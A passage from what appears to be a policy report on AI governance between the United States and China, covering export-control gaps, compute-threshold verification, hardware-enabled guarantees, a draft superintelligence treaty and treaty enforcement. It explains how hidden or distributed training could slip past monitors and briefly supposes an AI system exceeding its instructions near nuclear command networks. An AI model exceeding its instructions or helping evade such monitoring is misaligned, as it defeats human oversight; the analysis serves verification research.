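Some companies have complied with the letter of the US controls while still supplying much of what the controls were meant to deny. Nvidia responded to the October 2022 controls by modifying a leading chip to fall below the limits. A year later officials tightened the rules, partly to stop chip designers from doing this, as HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* recounts. Nvidia then sold the H20, a chip made for China that complied with the controls. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia had to write off $5.5 billion, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025). By then China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of the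 total smuggled.

It is debatable whether this was evasion, because Nvidia sold the chips openly and deceived nobody. It complied fully if the limits defined which chips were safe to sell, but if they were meant to slow down Chinese AI, it legally defeated their purpose. The American government could settle the question by changing its own rule, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on a new threshold, and the party benefiting from the old one could refuse.

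### Computing in third countries

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build AI models in local data centres and bring them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, an American technology analyst, who says the White House has stated that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

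Renting foreign computing power was generally legal, so these companies were using a gap in the rules. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department considered regulating such services in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority. The Biden administration's cap on chip exports would have limited supply to foreign data centres, but the Trump administration abandoned it and did not replace it for 18 months. In the meantime, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore.

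The rule of 16 November 2026 on rented computing closes much of the gap. It treats remote access as a form of diversion, like a physical shipment, and counts linked data centres together, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so a service that was lawful in October could become a violation early in 2027.

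China's foreign ministry accused the United States of repeatedly stretching the meaning of national security, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. The United States has weakened its own case by approving shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These approvals leave the purpose of its chip restrictions unclear, so it is difficult to accuse a Malaysian data centre of defeating that purpose.

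### Company pledges and distillation

In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models and protect the model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. These scores show how little outsiders can check, but they don't establish that any company cheated, because a company with a low score may have good security that it hasn't disclosed.

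The companies that signed further commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, which was an open failure to comply. A company that met the deadline with a framework too vague to constrain it would be closer to evasion, and much harder to criticise.

In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one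 factor among several.

Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models. Those terms are a contract between each company and its customers. A customer who breaks them can lose the account or face a lawsuit, but the Chinese government never agreed to them, and no treaty obliges it to enforce them. Distillation would amount to defection by China only if the government had promised to prevent it and then knowingly allowed it.

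### Telling evasion from error or incapacity

If the managerial school is right, most breaches are unintended, and a government that treats every false figure as a lie will start avoidable quarrels. The direction of the errors is a useful clue. Honest mistakes should go both ways. If overcounts and undercounts were equally likely, ten errors would all favour the reporting party only about once in a thousand times. Soviet whalers undercounted humpbacks, which the commission strictly limited and later protected, and overcounted fin whales, which they could legally hunt. A faulty instrument can also err in one direction, but it would do so even where the party had nothing to gain.

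Accurate secret records and forged documents are much stronger evidence of intent. If a government couldn't count its whale catch, it would have no correct figures to hide. This evidence usually comes from defectors, prosecutors or archives, often long after the damage is done. Secrecy alone is weaker evidence, because states also conceal legal weapons.

Explanations that change under pressure are an earlier sign of evasion. Russia denied having a new missile until the United States named it, and then had a precise range ready. Coats also counted Russia's repeated questions about how the Americans had detected the violation as evidence against it, but an innocent government would want to see the evidence too.

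A party's response to an offer of help can help show whether it is unable to comply or unwilling to. A party that lacks inspectors or equipment has good reason to accept them, whereas the Soviet Union spent years opposing observers who would have made its reports more credible. A rapid correction is harder to interpret. CFC-11 emissions fell after the scientists published their findings, which could mean that the Chinese authorities acted as soon as they knew, or that they could have acted earlier and chose not to.

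It also matters whether a government is responsible for evasion within its borders. The United States says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls, and may restrict their imports or tighten their licences. That is fair only if those governments could have stopped the evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's earlier failures will look like incapacity if it collects those figures and acts on the discrepancies, but that explanation will be much less convincing if it has collected nothing a year from now.

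## Writing checkable rules and detecting violations

The argument over Russia's 9M729 missile lasted for years partly because outsiders couldn't measure its range. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the rules. Drafters should design it together with the rules, because a small change of wording can determine whether anyone can check compliance.

### From a goal to a checkable claim

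Suppose the United States and China each want warning before the other trains a much more capable AI model. A promise to announce any "dangerous" model would be nearly impossible to verify, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. A promise about computing power is easier to check, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a rule under which each state must declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and allow monitoring of the run.

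That amount is a compute threshold. Drafters usually express it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that capacity, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, or about a month on 10,000 H100s.

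A numerical threshold alone is easy to get around. A company could split one run into several, or add more training to an existing model, so the drafters have to specify which computations count together. They also have to name the chips covered, say how the rule treats runs on rented machines in other countries, and set a deadline for declarations. Even then, the threshold will become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. As Daley points out, reasoning models can also gain new abilities without more training, by computing for longer when they answer.

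Once the wording is settled, a verifier has two claims to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as the claim that declared uses of computing power are what their owners say they are, and the second as the claim that there are no large undeclared uses. The second is harder to check because a state can't show inspectors the absence of a training run.

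Governments would also need to know what their own companies are doing. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Where governments have set compute thresholds, they have relied on companies' own figures. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical means of checking those figures.

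### Keeping track of the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a compute threshold into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable even if the threshold has to be lowered. If monitors can't tell what a known data centre is doing, they can insist, as a last resort, that it switch off. New chips come from a narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking new chips would also require access to China's own chip factories.

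The hard part of detecting violations is finding hidden chips. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then contain at most roughly a million chips, and only if one party held all the missing ones. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

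Cooling equipment reveals large facilities. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller facilities use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The table lists these visible signs and the time each facility would need to reach three thresholds, again at 40% of capacity.

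| H100-equivalents | Cooling visible from outside | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

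Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection falls off sharply below that size. Monitors can't rule out that a state has hidden a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider one at the upper end difficult to conceal.

Whether this is good enough depends on the compute threshold above which a run is banned. Four of the eight proposals compared set one, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A single facility small enough to escape notice would need years to exceed the highest threshold but only a few days to exceed the lowest.

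As algorithms improve, compute thresholds have to fall to cover the same abilities. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, as it has in the past, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in four years. Ten thousand hidden chips could then train it in about five weeks.

The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain because it rests on one open-source analysis of satellite images. The software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four cases are too few to establish where detection stops working, and intelligence agencies may do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and say that their range for concealed facilities is very uncertain. They do not consider gaming chips, legal or political obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic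 enforcement.

A cheater might not need a large building. To be safe, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will be able to spread a training run over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites of 1,000 chips could then replace one of 10,000, and none of them would have a cooling tower. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Tracking works well for chips made after monitoring begins, but less well for those already sold, including the many that smugglers have taken into China.

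### Checking what declared chips are doing

A known data centre can run both declared and undeclared work, so counting its chips isn't enough. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features built into chips, network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Their findings and those of Scher and Thiergart suggest the following levels of readiness.

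| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and activity logs | What the operator says it ran | Usable now, but needs other checks |
| Inspections and cameras | How many chips a site has and whether they stay there | Usable now, given access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Undeclared runs and hidden sites | Usable now, effectiveness unclear |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Needs development |
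| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total chip use matches the logs | Needs development |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the work took place as logged | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Signed totals from the chips themselves | Needs development and secure hardware |

Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, combines several of these. The operator logs what each chip did, inspectors verify the logs, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The share of chip time that can go unexplained shrinks as the number of chips and the period covered grow. A site with 20,000 H100s has 7.3 million chip-days a year, and an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 290,000 of them, so the site must account for 96% of its chips' time to rule one out. If ten such sites could work together on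 a run, they would have to account for 99.6%.

Inspectors can re-run randomly chosen stretches of the log and compare the results instead of repeating all of this work. If 4% of the stretches are false, 74 random samples give a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch. If only 0.4% are false, inspectors need about 750 samples for the same chance. They will catch cheating at these rates only if a re-run exposes every false entry, which is not yet true. Baker and colleagues say that catching code and data designed to pass the test is an open problem. An honest operator's log may also fail to match the re-run exactly, because the same computation on AI chips can give slightly different results each time.

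The operator must also hand over its code and data for the re-run, and an American laboratory is unlikely to send those to a Chinese computer. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that keeps the inputs private during computation and whose hardware and software both sides have examined. The inspectors would learn whether the log was accurate without seeing the model, but nobody has yet built such a data centre.

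Network traffic could also help reveal violations, because large-scale training requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data. A tap could record this traffic and check it against the declared work. Scher and Thiergart also propose a simpler restriction, which is to give each group of perhaps 128 chips fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to users but not the data needed to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the connection speeds without reading any code. However, this restriction wouldn't prevent small training runs, and a party could object that it also hampers permitted work.

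Power readings are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar measurements with 95% accuracy, but the data came from a cooperative setting. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise training. The power use of AI training can also resemble that of a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

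The human methods have a longer record. A secret training project needs engineers, and any of them might talk. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 30% chance of exposing a project in a given year. If the three methods were independent, their combined chance would be 66%, far more than the 11% that would deter a patient state in the repeated game. But they probably aren't independent, because a government can weaken all three by picking loyal staff and frightening the rest. The large Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for 17 years, which fits an annual chance of exposure closer to 6%, though one case is weak evidence.

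### Hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious method would make the chips produce the evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler computer called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can count operations, combine its count with those of other chips, and sign a statement with a secret digital key. Under the example rule, a state could prove that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

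If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors erase the key, so the chip can no longer sign anything. The designers could also make the chip destroy itself by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The design would be open source, so every party could inspect it, and the parties would have to monitor the factories that made the enclosures. The processors could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large run that has no licence to continue. The remote shut-offs discussed earlier might work this way.

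All of this depends on keeping the key secret from a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security or handle only simple rules. Existing chips aren't an adequate substitute. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against anyone determined to falsify the counts.

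Estimates of the time needed vary with the design. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a version built into new chips, and four more years before enough of the world's chips had it. Ansari argues that the parties should settle for tamper-evident hardware, which, like the seals used in nuclear inspections, reveals interference but doesn't necessarily prevent it. That standard is sensible for a declaration rule, since a broken seal gives the other side a reason to inspect, but it would be too weak for a shut-off, which has to keep working while its host attacks it.

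### What verifiers could do today

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of AI agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because members of a joint institution can see how it uses them. They could verify detailed rules on what data centres compute only after the five years of effort. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then, because the devices move around and armed forces won't let a rival inspect them.

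The ratings are deliberately cautious. They are based on the assumptions that algorithms and distributed training will advance rapidly, and that states will use AI for secret work that the agreement must still cover. Governments willing to tolerate intrusive inspections could start an agreement sooner. Scher and Thiergart find that most of the technical methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors with cameras and permission to enter could begin counting chips almost at once.

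The example rule could therefore start modestly, with the parties declaring their largest data centres and training runs, admitting inspectors to count the chips, and protecting whistleblowers. This would make it risky to hide a run in a declared facility, but it couldn't rule out a hidden run elsewhere.

### When an alarm is probably false

Verification methods make mistakes, and when violations are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose monitors screen 1,000 data centres, of which 5% are in breach. The screening flags 80% of the violating sites, but also 10% of the compliant ones.

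| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Compliant | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged sites are guilty, so about 30% of alarms are correct. To raise that to 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%. A second test with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first one's, but not if both tests classify the same climate simulations as AI training. With independent errors, the second test would flag 32 of the 40 guilty sites and about 10 of the 95 honest ones, so a site that failed both tests would be guilty about 77% of the time. But monitors who required both would catch only 64% of the cheaters.

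An alarm is far less likely to be correct in a search for hidden facilities. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized commercial building. If ten such sites were hidden among a million ordinary buildings, a test that wrongly flagged only 1% of the ordinary buildings would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Even if the test found all ten sites, only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

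An alarm should lead to a closer look, such as a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a site that another party suspects), and penalties should wait for the result. A party that treated every alarm as proof would soon wreck the agreement. If 20 honest sites each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a round of screening, there is an 88% chance of at least one false accusation per round.

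The number of such inspections matters, and states have argued over it before. Daley recounts that in 1963, during talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet leader Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site. If inspectors visited three of the 135 flagged data centres at random, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation, and seven visits would raise that to 92%. But if only one of about a hundred flagged sites were in violation, seven visits would find it only about 7% of the time. A small quota can deter widespread cheating but is a poor defence against a single secret project, unless inspectors have intelligence about where to look.

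### What inspectors learn by looking

Inspections also expose secrets unrelated to compliance. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this explains why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to be sure its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when permitted and prohibited work take place in the same building. A missile silo has one purpose and is visible from space, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

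AI data centres fall between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot, a weapons laboratory and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking whether a run exceeded the threshold might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and how its leading company trains models.

The repeated game can show how much this matters. Suppose that monitoring costs each state c per period in exposed secrets for as long as the agreement lasts. With the earlier payoffs, a state complies only if the chance d of detection in each period satisfies

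d ≥ 2(1 − δ)/[δ(2 − c)].

At a discount factor of 0.9, the required chance of detection is 11% if monitoring exposes nothing. It rises to 22% when c is 1 and to 44% when c is 1.5. When c is above about 1.8, even certain detection doesn't deter violations, because the agreement is then worth little more than having none. If raising the chance of detection means giving inspectors more access, c rises too, and there may be no level of access that satisfies both conditions.

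Daley describes a similar loop in politics. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of espionage. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because software that finds a hidden training run in power and shipping data can also reveal the timetable of a legal one. Scientists also can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but governments still had to decide whether anyone was likely to do it successfully.

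As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what information left the site. For example, a guarantee processor could report only whether a run exceeded the threshold. Daley says it remains conjecture whether such a system could work against a state adversary. Even yes-or-no answers would reveal some information, because a year of reports on large runs would show how often a company attempts them.

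### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed attempt to turn these methods into a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present techniques would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead through an executive council, with other states joining later. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is severe, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

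Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of capacity, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after four years the same chips could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify.

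A government might sign an agreement and then carry on in secret. Scher and colleagues respond that a covert project would need chips and researchers, and that the parties could monitor both. To find existing chips, the parties would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, power data, intelligence and challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each country would assume the other was not declaring all its chips. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues also reject monitoring only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

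Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance general AI, so watching researchers might be practical. The parties could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. In monitored training runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

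This is a serious answer, but a hidden facility could still break the compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think the smallest unconcealed facility that monitors could mostly detect would have 10,000 H100-equivalents. A state that hid that many could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and perform more than a hundred times that much computation in a year. The parties could make a large covert programme risky and keep it far smaller than an open one, but they couldn't be confident that nobody had crossed the threshold. The treaty would therefore rely heavily on its research restrictions, which are harder to define and inspect than limits on chips. AI systems that do research would weaken this safeguard further, because inspectors would have fewer human researchers to interview.

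Scher and colleagues concede that the effectiveness of their safeguards is hard to predict, and that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against that of abandoning the treaty. They would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and add the stricter controls later. A declaration rule like the one in the example could be an early step. Its threshold could be higher, and a missed run would do less harm than under a treaty meant to prevent all such runs.

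### Is verification impossible?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, rejects even a modest agreement with China. In September 2026, he argued that, unlike with the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

This is a fair description of the present for many rules, but Harack and colleagues' forecast for the next five years doesn't support the conclusion that verification is impossible.

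The contrast with nuclear weapons is also weaker than Sacks suggests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) examined three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI would be no greater than the ones nuclear arms control had overcome. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware that preserve privacy, and setting up an incomplete verification system early so that governments can close its gaps quickly. Nuclear arms control had gaps too. When the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections in 1963, they signed a treaty that left underground tests legal. An AI agreement could likewise cover very large training runs and leave out smaller ones that nobody can detect.

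Sacks also argues that China would race ahead if the United States paused. "It's pretty clear they're not going to stop," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Inspectors can't refute this claim because it is about China's interests. Daley accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint, and expects the leading state to refuse monitoring if it thinks its lead will be decisive. On the Chinese side, a social media account linked to state media wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that its safety rules bound American companies.

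Some US and Chinese experts are at least working on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn governance goals into checkable claims and verify them through oversight, proof and infrastructure. They write that available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research and testing. They don't speak for their governments, but their paper makes it harder to claim that nobody in China would discuss verification.

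Verification also doesn't have to be perfect to deter a patient state, unless cheating could win a lasting lead. In that case, the speed of verification would matter more than its certainty. A hidden facility with 10,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, so inspectors who needed two months to gain access would arrive after the model had been completed and perhaps copied elsewhere.

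Daley recommends that the two countries start testing methods together before they negotiate a treaty, as an international group of seismologists did for nuclear tests. That group worked for two decades, which is far too slow for AI. IFP likewise recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. Ansari cites an estimate that if engineers started developing meters for new AI chips today, the meters would not be in widespread use until 2032 at the earliest.

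## Responding to a violation so that cheating does not pay

Inspectors may catch a state in a forbidden training run, but the state loses nothing until someone acts on their report. In the repeated game, the other side responded to cheating by no longer cooperating. Real parties first have to agree that a breach occurred and who was responsible. Then they need a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating, and a way to lift it once the violator complies.

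### Who decides that a breach occurred

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its stockpile. The UN Security Council backed the deal in Resolution 2118 and decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again.

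Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015. But the promised measures needed a new resolution, which any of the Council's five permanent members could veto. In February 2017, China and Syria's ally Russia vetoed sanctions. That autumn the investigators also blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

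The veto had now stopped both the fact-finding and the punishment. OPCW members, none of whom has a veto there, restored the fact-finding in 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty compared with what the Council had promised. The United States had already bombed Syrian targets, alone in 2017 and with Britain and France in 2018.

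If an AI agreement relied on the Security Council to punish violations, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself. Its drafters could at least assign fact-finding to a technical body that decides by majority, so that a government with a veto could not also suppress the report.

### Who answers for a company

The violator of an AI agreement may well be a company. International law generally holds a state responsible for a company's conduct only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, although the state may also have a duty to prevent harm. A government could therefore tolerate a forbidden training run and deny having ordered it. An AI treaty could close this gap by copying the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for all their national activities in space, including those of private companies.

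Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar principle for companies that handle chips. A registry would record every transfer of an advanced chip, and if a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Each company would then have a reason to vet its customers. But a shell company could take the blame and dissolve, so the company that sold it the chips might have to share the liability.

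Blame is harder to assign when an AI system carries out an attack. Security experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The system could have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposes a military hotline for such incidents.

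Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Preventing an AI World War*, point out that this ambiguity could provoke retaliation against an innocent government or help a guilty one avoid blame. They cite a 2015 agreement in which Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to hack for commercial secrets and to help with each other's investigations. The number of attacks that security companies traced to groups in China then fell sharply, though analysts say the decline began before the agreement.

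An AI agreement could require a state to stop a suspected violation, preserve the logs and admit investigators within a fixed number of days of a request. Because a government's response is easier to observe than its intent, the other parties could penalise a refusal without having to prove who ordered the activity.

### Reversing the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran designed a "snapback", a way to restore UN sanctions that no veto could block. The UN Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes, and no veto from a permanent member, to impose sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, which ended the earlier UN sanctions on Iran, any state in the deal could complain of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, they returned automatically. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions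 back could veto that resolution, and members friendly to Iran could not use a veto to stop them from returning.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months failed by the same vote a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

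Iran, Russia and China say the snapback had no legal effect because the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. The United States met a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to trigger the snapback two years after leaving the deal and most of the Council held that it no longer had the right. The mechanism worked as designed in 2025, but it couldn't make Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered void. A treaty with a snapback should say who may trigger it and whether a party loses that right by breaking the agreement.

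The Europeans also waited until about seven weeks before their right to trigger the snapback expired. By then, Iran had been exceeding the deal's enrichment limits since 2019 and enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, since 2021. A snapback that restores every sanction at once is hard to use against a small breach, and using it leaves little to threaten afterwards. An AI agreement could have several smaller snapbacks, each restoring a single restriction.

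### Penalties for those who leave

A member can also escape a penalty by leaving. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. After inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations, it gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, claiming to have already served all but one day of the required three months' notice. The Security Council did not impose sanctions over its nuclear programme until after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

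In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand their nuclear material and equipment back. Exporters of AI chips could include the same condition in their contracts. A remote shut-off would be more useful, because a state can refuse to return the chips, just as North Korea would very likely have refused to return a reactor.

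The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had the same weakness. A country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of it. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave, and it never made the extra cuts.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studies how treaties can avoid this problem. No authority can make states join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The earlier example of ten states, in which each contribution takes 4 from the contributor and gives 1 to every state, shows how restrictive this condition is. Suppose members contribute only while each of them gains by it.

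- With five members, each gets 5 − 4 = 1. If one leaves, the other four can only break even, so they stop, and the leaver gets nothing. Nobody leaves.
- With six members, each gets 2. If one leaves, the other five carry on, and the leaver gets 5. The sixth member therefore leaves.

The treaty holds at five members, and the ten states together get 30 instead of the possible 60. If each contribution were twice as valuable, the treaty would hold at only three members, and the states would get 48 of a possible 160. Barrett found more generally that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from them.

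In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett explained why the Montreal Protocol did much better. The Protocol banned trade between members and non-members in ozone-destroying substances and in some products containing them. Suppose, in the example, that trade with each other state is worth 1 and that members trade only with members. When five others have joined, a state gets 7 by joining and 9 by staying out. When seven others have joined, it gets 11 by joining and still 9 by staying out. Beyond that tipping point, everyone joins and nobody gains by leaving. The Protocol couldn't take effect until at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which helped it start with enough members. By 2009 every country in the UN had joined.

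The trade ban is also a credible threat, because once most trade takes place among members, they lose little by refusing to trade with the rest. Kyoto's penalty depended on the violator's consent, whereas Montreal's took effect when a country stayed out. The ban was fair to outsiders, since a non-member could avoid it by showing that it obeyed the rules.

### How heavy a penalty can be

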